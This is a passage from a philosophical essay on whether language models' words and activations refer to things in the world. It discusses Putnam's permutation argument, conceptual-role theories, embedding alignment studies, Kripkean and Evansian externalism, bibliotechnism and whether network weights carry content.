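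*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that this kind of training directs a model's states towards human beliefs. If all the judges had thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, the same procedure would have favoured "Sydney". This is a good objection, but biology has a similar problem. Frogs snap at flies and at other small, dark, moving things, and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these the frog's brain represents. The objection is also weaker when a computer checks the answers. For example, developers can reward a model for writing programs that pass a test, and whether a program passes does not depend on what anyone believes.

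Another critic, Jumbly Grindrod, finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether a model means anything, when models already write well without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that writing well and having meaningful states are separate matters. Very simple animals have states that are about things, and a complicated system could produce impressive text without having any such states.

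They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough to connect words to the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its activations encoded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers changed the activations for one square from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

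This shows that the model used a representation of something that can't be read from any single move in the list. But the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal, and ordinary text is much messier. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains. It is also unclear why the activations should be about a board, since the model has never encountered a physical one, and anything else with 64 positions that changed according to the same rules would fit them equally well.

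### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill would say that this last worry takes reference too seriously, because reference can't be all there is to meaning. Words such as "justice" are meaningful although we can't point to anything they refer to, and we understand "perpetual motion machine" although none could exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in content although both refer to Venus.

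They think a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role in relation to other concepts. For example, we could recognise a postage stamp made of glass, one too small to see, or one that exists only online, though nobody learned the concept by considering all these cases. We can do this because we know that a stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. This also lets the meaning change with the concepts around it. When credit cards became a way of paying, we didn't need a new definition of "stamp" to know that we could buy stamps with one.

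In an example from Ned Block, the equation $f=ma$ relates force, mass and acceleration but doesn't define any of them separately. Most people who use the equation can say little about what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about mass still have meaning. On this view, whether a language model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to each other, so we can't settle the question just by observing that the model trained on text or that its task was to predict the next word.

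Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. On their view, the octopus is missing some of the concept of a coconut, much as people who had never heard of hydrogen were missing some of the concept of water but still meant something by "water". This is a reasonable reply to the claim that models have no meaning at all, but the comparison makes the octopus's gap look smaller than it is, because people who knew no chemistry could still find water.

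### Why structure leaves the interpretation open

Conceptual roles should work best for logical words, since a word like "and" doesn't refer to an object. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a symbol means "and" if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. But more than one interpretation of the symbols fits the same pattern of combinations.

An electronic gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 can compute either AND or OR, depending on what 1 and 0 stand for. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the output is true only when both inputs are true, which is AND. If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is OR.

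| Inputs | Output | If 1 is true | If 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false AND false = false | true OR true = true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false AND true = false | true OR false = true |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true AND false = false | false OR true = true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true AND true = true | false OR false = false |

It doesn't help to add more gates. A gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 computes NOT on either interpretation, and a gate that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 changes from OR to AND. However large the circuit, we can swap true and false throughout and get another consistent interpretation. (Whether a physical device computes anything apart from somebody's interpretation is a wider question.)

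Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the table for such a gate to argue against the conceptual-role theory. Its 1s and 0s could stand for high and low voltage, or for bright and dim lights, and then they would have nothing to do with logic. A model that follows the rules for "and" therefore means conjunction by it only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's sentences express nothing, so they conclude that its "and" is meaningless too.

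The same trick works for whole languages. English\* is an imaginary language with the same sentences as English but different meanings. In a small version, the only cities are Rome and Oslo. In English\*, "Rome" refers to Oslo, "Oslo" refers to Rome, and people call a city "warm" when the other city is warm. If it is warm in Rome and cold in Oslo, "Rome is warm" is true in English. It is also true in English\*, where it means that the city other than Oslo is warm. "Oslo is warm" is false in both languages.

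Hilary Putnam proved in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that we can do this for any language. We exchange the things that names refer to, and then change what the predicates apply to so that every sentence stays true or false as before. If $\pi$ is a rule that pairs each object with exactly one object, $a$ is what a name refers to, and $P$ is the set of things to which a predicate applies, then

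$$a\in P \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \pi(a)\in\pi(P).$$

In the example, $\pi$ swaps Rome and Oslo. In his own example, Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" to involve cherries and trees, and the sentence remains true in exactly the same possible circumstances.

Speakers of English\* could therefore write exactly the same books as speakers of English. If we trained two identical networks on the two sets of books, with the same random numbers, we would get the same weights, so nothing in the weights could show whether "Rome" referred to Rome or Oslo.

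### Does the argument prove too much?

This argument shows that the weights alone don't settle what a model's words refer to, but something else still could. A photograph of one identical twin might look exactly like a photograph of the other, but it is still a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Similarly, a model's training text came from people who used "Rome" to refer to Rome, even if speakers of English\* could have written the same text.

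Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that facts outside a speaker's head help to fix reference, so they can't reject this appeal to history in principle. They object instead that most effects don't represent their causes. This is true, and it's why Coelho Mollo and Millière require selection as well as a causal connection. The two sides then disagree about whether training is the right kind of selection, which the relabelling argument doesn't address.

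However, relying on history implies that two identical files can differ in meaning, which many people will find hard to believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting weights happen, by an extraordinary coincidence, to match those of a fully trained model. It would respond to every input in the same way. On their view, its states would have no content, because nothing selected them for anything, though a little further training would soon start to give them some. Someone who thinks that meaning consists in conceptual roles would have to say that the two models' states have the same meaning. Still, the photographs of the twins show that a difference in meaning between identical files is not absurd.

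The relabelling argument also applies to brains. Suppose neuroscientists had a complete record of how a person's neurons affected each other, but no information about the eyes, the hands or anything else outside the brain. They could give the record more than one consistent interpretation, just as we can with the gate. If this showed that a model's states are meaningless, it would also show that our brain states are meaningless. Putnam developed the permutation argument to raise a problem about human language.

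The obvious reply is that people's words have causal connections to things, as when Rome causes people to say "Rome". Putnam objected that "causes" is another word, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. David Lewis answered in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that causation itself fixes reference, however we interpret the word "causes". Lewis also thought that some interpretations are better than others because the properties they assign to words are more natural. For example, "warm" is more likely to mean warm than to mean that some other city is warm. If these replies work for people, the argument can't rule out reference in models unless someone also shows that the models' causal connections are of the wrong sort.

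The gate shows what such a connection can do. Suppose that each input is 1 when a particular door is open, and that an output of 1 sets off an alarm. If we take 1 to mean true, the gate outputs 1 when the first door is open AND the second door is open. If we take 1 to mean false, it outputs 1 when it is false that the first door is closed OR the second door is closed. Both descriptions mean that both doors are open. We can still choose between AND and OR, but the choice no longer affects what we can infer about the doors from the alarm.

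### Matching models without a dictionary

Although structure alone can't connect words to things, it can be enough to connect one set of words to another. For example, an English model might place "cat" and "dog" 1 unit apart, "dog" and "car" 4 apart, and "cat" and "car" 4.5 apart. A French model might place "chat" and "chien" 1.1 apart, "chien" and "voiture" 4.1 apart, and "chat" and "voiture" 4.6 apart. Somebody who knew neither language could match the closest pairs, which leaves "car" for "voiture". Since "dog" is nearer to "car" than "cat" is, and "chien" is nearer to "voiture" than "chat" is, "dog" must match "chien". This method works only when the structure is asymmetrical enough to rule out other matchings. If all the distances within each model were equal, any of the six possible matchings would fit.

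Real languages are asymmetrical enough for this to work fairly well. Piantadosi and Hill cite Lample and colleagues (2017), who translated between languages by aligning the representations of text-based models, without being told which words or phrases matched.

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on a shared model of reality. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether pictures an image model treats as similar have captions a language model treats as similar. Better language models tended to agree more with image models. But the agreement was low, at most about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers needed matching pictures and captions to measure it.

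In "Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, a method for translating vectors between models that turn a whole text into a single vector. The translator trains without matching pairs, which are vectors for the same text from both models. It learns to produce vectors that are hard to tell from the second model's own and that return to the original vectors when translated back. For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was as high as 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The researchers could also recover some information about the original texts from the translated vectors.

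Later work has weakened the case for a single shared representation. "Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even without real agreement. After a correction for this, most of the large-scale convergence disappeared, although networks still tended to place the same items close together. "Back into Plato's Cave" (2026) found that the agreement between image and language models falls substantially when researchers measure it on millions of examples instead of about a thousand. These results mainly concern the comparison of text with images, so they are weaker evidence against vec2vec, which compares text with text.

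Even perfect alignment between two language models wouldn't show that either had contact with the world. If there were a French\* that differed from French in the way English\* differs from English, models of French\* and English\* would have the same weights as models of French and English, and would align just as well. "Rome" would match the French word "Rome" whichever city both referred to. The experiments are still evidence against the view that a model's numbers are an arbitrary code. Two models can arrive at similar structures independently, presumably because the people who wrote their training texts were describing much the same world.

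Alignment is more informative when one of the structures is already connected to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021) in which a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colours, such as which colours resemble each other. Patel and Pavlick then gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with the numbers that specify colours on a screen. As with the dictionary, these few connections were enough for the models to place many other words, but someone who could see colours had to supply them.

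### What images, sensors and action add

Images distinguish English from English\*. A photograph captioned "Rome" would show Rome in an English book and Oslo in an English\* one. Two networks, one trained on the words and pictures in English books and the other on those in English\* books, would therefore end up with different weights.

*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, in Searle's view, adding cameras and microphones to the Chinese Room would supply "just more Chinese". The person in the room would receive more symbols but still wouldn't know what any of them meant. This is a good reason to doubt that a camera is enough for understanding, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can help determine what the symbols are about, since signals from our own eyes also reach the brain as patterns of electrical activity.

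Coelho Mollo and Millière have a different reason for thinking that images are not enough. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their captions. This connects its representations of words to its representations of pictures, but it was trained only to judge whether a picture and a caption belong together. A network could do that by tracking patterns in pixels, so they doubt that its states have the function of representing anything beyond those patterns. Other systems attach an image processor to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this does not change whether the language model's states refer to things in the world.

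Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically connect its words to the world either. In their 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a language model that turns spoken requests into instructions for a separate system that moves the robot. The language model's states gain no new reference merely because the other system moves the robot.

They think the case is different for newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from a combination of images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its actions. A robot trying to pick up a cup will miss if its internal state puts the cup in the wrong place. Training can then favour states because they help the robot pick up the cup. This is close to what Harnad wanted, a system that could recognise, sort and describe the things its symbols refer to.

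A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary objects that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states produce the right behaviour, and asks what the difference is. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account there may be little difference, since they allow very simple systems to have states that are about something. Anyone who expects meaning to involve understanding will find this standard too easy to meet. They also warn that if a model's states do have content, it may not correspond to any human concept. A state that we label "cup" might track some feature of the world that is useful for predicting text or moving an arm, but that we have no word for.

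## Can a model inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text?

Perhaps "Rome" in a model's output refers to the city because the people who wrote its training text used the name for the city. Semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside its user's head, gives this idea some support.

### Chains of use

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued against philosophers' earlier view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Some people's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. This belief is false, but it is still about Einstein, not about whoever did invent the bomb. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of somebody who thinks that Botticelli is a kind of pasta but can still report that the people at the next table were talking about Botticelli.

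Kripke's alternative is a chain of uses. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it eventually reaches speakers who never met the person. When we say "Aristotle", we refer to Aristotle because our use of the name goes back to him, even if we know nothing about how it reached us.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because those were the liquids people used it for.

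Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. In their example, Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads a short article that says only that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. Luke sends the sentence to a friend at a picnic, where some ants happen to have formed the same sentence in the sand. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Knowledge of Peano cannot explain the difference, since Luke's only real belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke's use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

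A language model could learn the name from the same article. Like Luke, it would receive only strings of symbols, as sceptics point out, but in both cases the strings have a history that connects them to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen claim that a lack of experience and knowledge doesn't prevent a model's words from referring, though they don't claim to have shown that the words do refer. That depends on whether the model's use of a name continues the chain in the right way.

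They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most of us would accept that he could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that words need sensory contact with things. But Izzy is a person, and in one message he asks to be let out, so the example doesn't show whether something without wishes or intentions could refer.

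In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a version of externalism that doesn't require intentions. On their view, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of what a model has stored under "Peano" ultimately comes from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of the information is wrong.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. They argue that if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has stored under that name, the model is talking about the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. Part of this objection depends on the mistaken idea that a word has the same vector in every context. A model could store separate information about different people with the same name. But an ordinary bank customer may not appear in the training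 text at all, so Cappelen and Dever's principle would also have to cover information in the prompt.

### The aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke himself thought a causal connection was not enough. Suppose he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. His use of the name traces back causally to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. Kripke concluded that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke's chain is therefore a chain of intentions. If models have no intentions, they can't be part of it.

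Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, because small children use names successfully without a clear idea of what reference is. They leave open whether models could have even that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit but think that, as with "bat", it requires the right concept, and they see nothing like a concept in the way models process tokens. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea answers that we could say the same about neurons, yet people have intentions.

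Kripke's aardvark example may also show less than he thought. It shows that a new intention can break a chain of reference, but not that every link needs an intention. Someone who keeps using "Napoleon" as others do has done nothing to give the name a new reference. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends a view of this sort, on which training preserves the reference of names, so a model needs no mental states to inherit it.

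Wheeler disagrees in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* because training treats online posts only as data about word sequences. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which would not continue the philosophers' use of the word. But counting a word does not involve using it, whereas a model produces names in the sorts of context in which people used them. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence.

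In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, Green (2025) calls the causal strategy "needlessly controversial" and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words, such as promising and warning. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach.

### Meaning without mental states

Speakers' intentions can give words their meaning when a convention begins without being what gives them meaning in every later use. Grindrod (2024) uses this distinction in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* to argue that a model's output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states. The argument draws on two theories of language.

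Gareth Evans doubted Kripke's view that a name keeps its reference as long as each speaker intends to use it as the person they learned it from did. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo intended to use it as others did, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. Evans later suggested that each name belongs to a practice with producers and consumers. Producers can recognise the thing named and add new information about it. Consumers depend on that information, as everyone alive today does with the name "Aristotle".

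Grindrod argues that models are consumers of names. They have information associated with each name and can use it flexibly to answer questions, but they depend on people for contact with the things named. This concedes to sceptics that models take no part in the activity that keeps words connected to the world. Evans, however, thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod drops this condition, so the argument relies on a modified version of Evans's theory.

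The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, is that a word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit from its having a certain effect. Declarative sentences, for example, survive partly because they often give hearers true beliefs. An occurrence of a word has its meaning because it belongs to this history of reproduction, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. A model's words have such a history, unlike the ants' marks, and Grindrod suggests that training makes a model sensitive to the reasons people had for using those words. This suggestion is tentative, as Grindrod accepts that a word's function plays a different role in a model's output than in human speech.

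Ostertag raises another objection to theories that rely on history alone. Whenever people have used the word "water" near water, oxygen has been there too, since water contains it. The history of the word can explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because even chemists use "water" differently in different experiments. Any ordinary water will do for a warm bath, but some experiments require a particular mix of isotopes.

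This is a problem for the theory, but it concerns how a word first gets its reference. A model would only have to borrow the reference that "water" already has among English speakers, however the word got it. The difficulty is again whether borrowing requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but doubts that either is true.

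### Models as libraries

Some people who deny that models have minds still think the models' output can be meaningful. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology that, like writing, printing or libraries, lets people use what others have learned. She set out the idea with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in a 2025 *Science* article.

Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) compares models to old library card catalogues. Somebody who uses a chatbot to write a job application is drawing on the work of the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier ones. On this view, a prompt selects which part of the distribution of human writing the model samples from, and even asking a model to act as an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi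 also says that models don't plan, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on rhyming verse, but the comparison with libraries doesn't depend on that claim.

Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of this view called bibliotechnism, which holds that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning in their output must derive from the meaning of human writing. That is easy to accept for a library's copy of a book, but harder for the sentences a language model produces that nobody has written before.

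### How a new sentence could have derived meaning

Lederman and Mahowald consider a series of simple machines, starting with a photocopier. In their example, a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it without anyone intending it to. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the biographer used the name for him on the original page.

Some language models do almost nothing but copy their training text. One example is a model that searches its training text for the last thousand words of the text so far, then adds a word that came next there. A sequence of a thousand words hardly ever occurs twice, so the model nearly always has only one way to continue and copies the original.

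The other extreme is a model that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. But nearly all its sentences are gibberish, and it would produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by chance. Lederman and Mahowald judge that the words in this sentence have meaning but the sentence as a whole does not, because nothing in the training text is responsible for how the words fit together.

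Models that work with two or three words at a time are harder to classify. Suppose a training text contains only "Shakespeare wrote plays" and "Mozart wrote operas". A two-word model chooses each word based only on the one before. After "wrote", it gives "plays" and "operas" a probability of 0.5 each, whoever did the writing, so half its sentences about Shakespeare say that he wrote operas. A three-word model, which uses the previous two words, would avoid this mistake. But if both sentences had "also wrote" instead of "wrote", it would make the same mistake, because "also wrote" doesn't show who did the writing.

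Lederman and Mahowald say that short phrases from such models may be meaningful, but that longer sentences probably aren't, because their parts have too little to do with each other. A model that looks at more words will keep track of more of the sentence, so their account seems to imply that there is no sharp line between models that produce meaningful sentences and models that don't.

The next machine replaces each name in a sentence with one drawn at random from its data, without predicting any words. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written or thought this, and it is false because Plato was born nearly two thousand years earlier, but we can easily understand it. "Plato" gets its meaning from people who wrote about Plato, the other words get theirs from the original sentence, and the machine reliably preserves the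 structure that makes them a sentence. So the whole sentence can have derived meaning even though nobody wrote it.

To extend this to large language models, Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model must preserve intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Being grammatical isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. An intelligible sentence doesn't have to be true, so a model that invents facts can still preserve intelligibility.

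They also propose a rough test of whether a model is sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text. A model trained on intelligible text should reliably produce intelligible output, and one trained on gibberish should produce gibberish. Large language models appear to pass. The size of the units a model works with doesn't matter. A model that picked single letters at random would produce meaningful words only by luck, but one that chose each letter based on the previous nine might produce real words reliably enough to pass. If this is right, it also answers the complaint that tokens don't correspond to units of meaning.

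### Can copying preserve meaning if the text changes?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful but deny that model outputs are meaningful in the same way. They argue for this with a dilemma about what it takes to understand a sentence.

If a reader can understand a sentence without agreeing with its producer about what it means, then intelligibility is very easy to achieve, because any string of words could mean something in some possible language. Calling a model's output intelligible would then mean only that readers can give it a meaning, which is the "ersatz" meaning that Hattiangadi and Schoubye already accept. If understanding does require agreement with the producer, then a model's output is not intelligible, because the model has no interpretation of its words for a reader to agree with.

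Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. Lederman and Mahowald define intelligibility by the conventions of English, not of any possible language. They also accept that a sentence formed by the wind can be intelligible but meaningless, so they aren't relying on intelligibility alone. In their view, a model's output has meaning because of how it comes from meaningful text. The other half assumes that a sentence has no meaning unless its producer gives it one, which is the point in dispute.

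Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model is sensitive only to the statistics of its training text, so text in English\* would have given it the same weights. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English\* as from a page of English. If its copies of English pages are meaningful, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, then a machine can pass on meaning that it can't detect.

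Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument in the example of someone who copies Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* so carelessly that the copy no longer preserves what she meant. A language model changes its sources much more than that. If it changed them at random, its output would have no derived meaning, as with the single-word model. But "Plato was born in 1564" suggests that even a large change can produce a meaningful sentence, as long as it follows the way English sentences get their meaning from their parts. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) also defends derived meaning.

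If models can produce derived meaning, their output can mean something before anybody reads it, just as the accidental photocopy refers to Shakespeare even if nobody reads it. But models might still only pass on what people have already thought, and bibliotechnists accept something close to this view.

### A new name for Robespierre

Derived meaning is harder to find when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had used that name for Robespierre, the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text.

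In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names some of its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Here the things named are new as well. They don't report testing a model on this task, though they had good reason to think models could do it.

On the standard theory, somebody who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. Bibliotechnists deny that models have intentions, so they need to find a suitable intention in a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources of this intention other than the training text.

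Models write well even when no one judges their answers during training, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could invent names without this feedback too. This is a reason to doubt that a model's words get their reference from the aims of the people who judge its answers.

A chatbot's words, including new names, might refer to whatever they appear to refer to because its makers intended them to. Similarly, a very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the display still refers to that temperature because the maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining that one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the new name "Marion Starlight" referred to Robespierre only when the second team's model produced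 it.

Wheeler defends this option in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. Suppose a bank's computer sends an email to one of two Samuels who share an account. Even if nobody at the bank has either of them in mind, the name refers to the right one because of what the bank and its customers set the system up to do. Wheeler thinks the designers' aims determine what a chatbot's names refer to in the same way, while an exact duplicate that arose by chance would say nothing true or false. Externalists already accept that identical files can differ in meaning because of their histories. They could accept that the two teams' purposes make a difference too, though it is less obvious why those purposes should matter when the training text is the same.

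The person who asks for a new name may intend it to refer to whoever best fits the description that follows, in which case the human prompt would give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald reply with a case in which a model receives random prompts, perhaps from the single-word model, through a process that nobody set up with any particular output in mind. By chance, one prompt matches their request for a new name word for word, and the model gives the same answer about Marion Starlight. They think the name still refers to Robespierre, although nobody intended it to.

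This is the most direct test of the idea that meaning comes from the human prompt. The model processes the same tokens in the same way whoever or whatever wrote them, so it would be surprising if who wrote the prompt determined whether the output meant anything. Even if the new name refers to Robespierre in one case and to nobody in the other, the other words in the answer, such as "pamphlet" and "monarchy", could have their derived meanings in both cases.

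Lederman and Mahowald consider readers' intentions the most promising of the four options for bibliotechnists. Readers take "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, and perhaps that is enough for the name to mean him. But the simplest version of this proposal is too broad, because it would also give meaning to a sentence that the wind happened to form in the sand.

Cappelen and Dever propose a more careful version, that we should interpret words in whatever way gives readers the most knowledge. On this view, marks that the wind makes at random have no meaning, because we can't learn anything reliable from them. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded to English speakers like "rain". We could use the croak to forecast the weather, but it would be a sign of rain, as smoke is a sign of fire, and not the English word "rain". Lederman and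 Mahowald conclude that this option needs more work, not that it must fail.

One possible repair is to combine the readers' role with the history of the words. Unlike the frog's croak, every familiar word in the description of Marion Starlight came from English speakers. If those words have derived meaning, readers can use them to work out whom the new name stands for. We would still need to explain why the name refers to Robespierre before anybody has read it, if it does.

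### If none of the rescues works

Lederman and Mahowald treat the problem as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, a view interpretationists may hold. A model that intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre could introduce the name just as a person would. They don't think this requires consciousness, and they doubt that models are conscious.

They also have some sympathy for a more modest response, which accepts that most of what models write has derived meaning but denies that the names they invent refer to anything. They worry that this makes some apparently meaningful text meaningless. That may be only a small problem, because we understand stories about Sherlock Holmes although the name picks out no real person, and a description of Marion Starlight could be intelligible in the same way. This defense works less well for the picture, because the parts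 that the model names are on the screen.

Bibliotechnists could instead appeal to the conventions for introducing names. English speakers often write sentences such as "Call the tower on the left Zib", and afterwards "Zib" refers to the tower. If a model wrote such a sentence and it had derived meaning, the new name might get its reference from the familiar words that introduce it. Bibliotechnists would then have to give up the standard theory that only an intention can introduce a name, but photocopied words already refer without an intention behind each occurrence.

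Grindrod also mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that what happens after someone uses a word can help determine what it referred to. If historians read the chatbot's answer and began to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", their use of the name could establish that it referred to him in that answer.

Text from models does enter human writing. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) cite an estimate that researchers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They argue that if a community's habits help to determine what its words mean, text from models can change those meanings once people adopt it. They leave open whether the text has any meaning of its own. If a computer deletes a text before anyone sees it, later use by people couldn't give a reference to an invented name in that text.

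## Do weights carry content when nothing is running?

A model has to run to produce text, even text that a computer deletes unread. Much of the time, though, a model's file sits unused on a disk, and the claim that weights mean nothing without a prompt is most plausible then. To assess this claim, we need to know which part of a neural network could have content.

Philosophers call the physical or computational item that carries a content the vehicle of that content. In the written sentence "rain is falling", the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is that rain is falling. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" for both. A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean a direction in a model's activations or the bridge itself. The distinction matters here because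 a model might represent bridges even if we didn't know which of its numbers represented them.

### Activations or weights?

Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that activations refer to things and can be true or false. This is a natural choice, because only the activations change when the input changes from cats to tax law. An idle model has no activations, so on this view it isn't representing anything. But they also say the weights encode what the model has learned, and knowledge is normally about something.

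In *How do connectionist networks compute?* (*Cognitive Processing*, 2005), O'Brien and Opie argue that weights are representations too. They think a process counts as computation only if the contents of some representations shape how it unfolds. In a network, the weights turn the input into activations in the hidden (middle) layer. Those activations affect later steps, but they can't explain the step that produced them. If weights had no content, they argue, this step would just associate one pattern with another.

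Their example is a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell designed to sort colours. Its input is the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each of 61 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 5. The 61 input units feed three hidden units, which feed five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. Laakso and Cottrell used measurements from 523 colour samples, and the trained network classified over 90% correctly.

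O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks of this kind to nearly perfect accuracy and compared the hidden-layer weights of all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered around zero, so networks with the same skill had quite different weights. Part of the reason may be that hidden units can trade places without affecting what a network does. The result seems to support William Ramsey's 1997 argument that calling weights representations explains nothing. Everything a network has learned is spread over all its weights, and no single weight stands for anything in particular, whereas in a conventional program we can point to the rule that governs a particular step.

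O'Brien and Opie respond by looking at weights in groups. Each hidden unit has 61 incoming weights, one for each wavelength, so we can plot them as a curve. They trained further networks on about 25 samples each of red, green and blue. In a typical network, the curve for each of the three hidden units looked like the average spectrum of a different color's samples.

The resemblance affects what the network does. Suppose light has only three wavelengths (short, medium and long) and a unit weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A red surface that reflects 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 of the light gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.77. A blue surface that reflects 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 gives only 0.21. The unit responds strongly to red because its weights have roughly the shape of a red spectrum.

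This resemblance is less surprising given how networks learn. In standard training, each example changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by some multiple of the input. The final weights are therefore the random starting weights plus a weighted sum of the spectra in the training data. The claim that weights only record statistics is almost literally true of this network, but one of those statistics is roughly what red things have in common, and the network uses it to recognise red things.

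Resemblance alone can't make the weights about colour, because the same curve might also resemble a share price over 61 days. The obvious candidates for what else is needed are the training history and how the network uses the weights. The multiplication also explains the unit's response without any mention of content, as Ramsey could point out. But if we know that a unit's weights match an average red spectrum, we can predict how it will respond to a new red surface without doing the sum, which is a reason to describe the weights in terms of colour.

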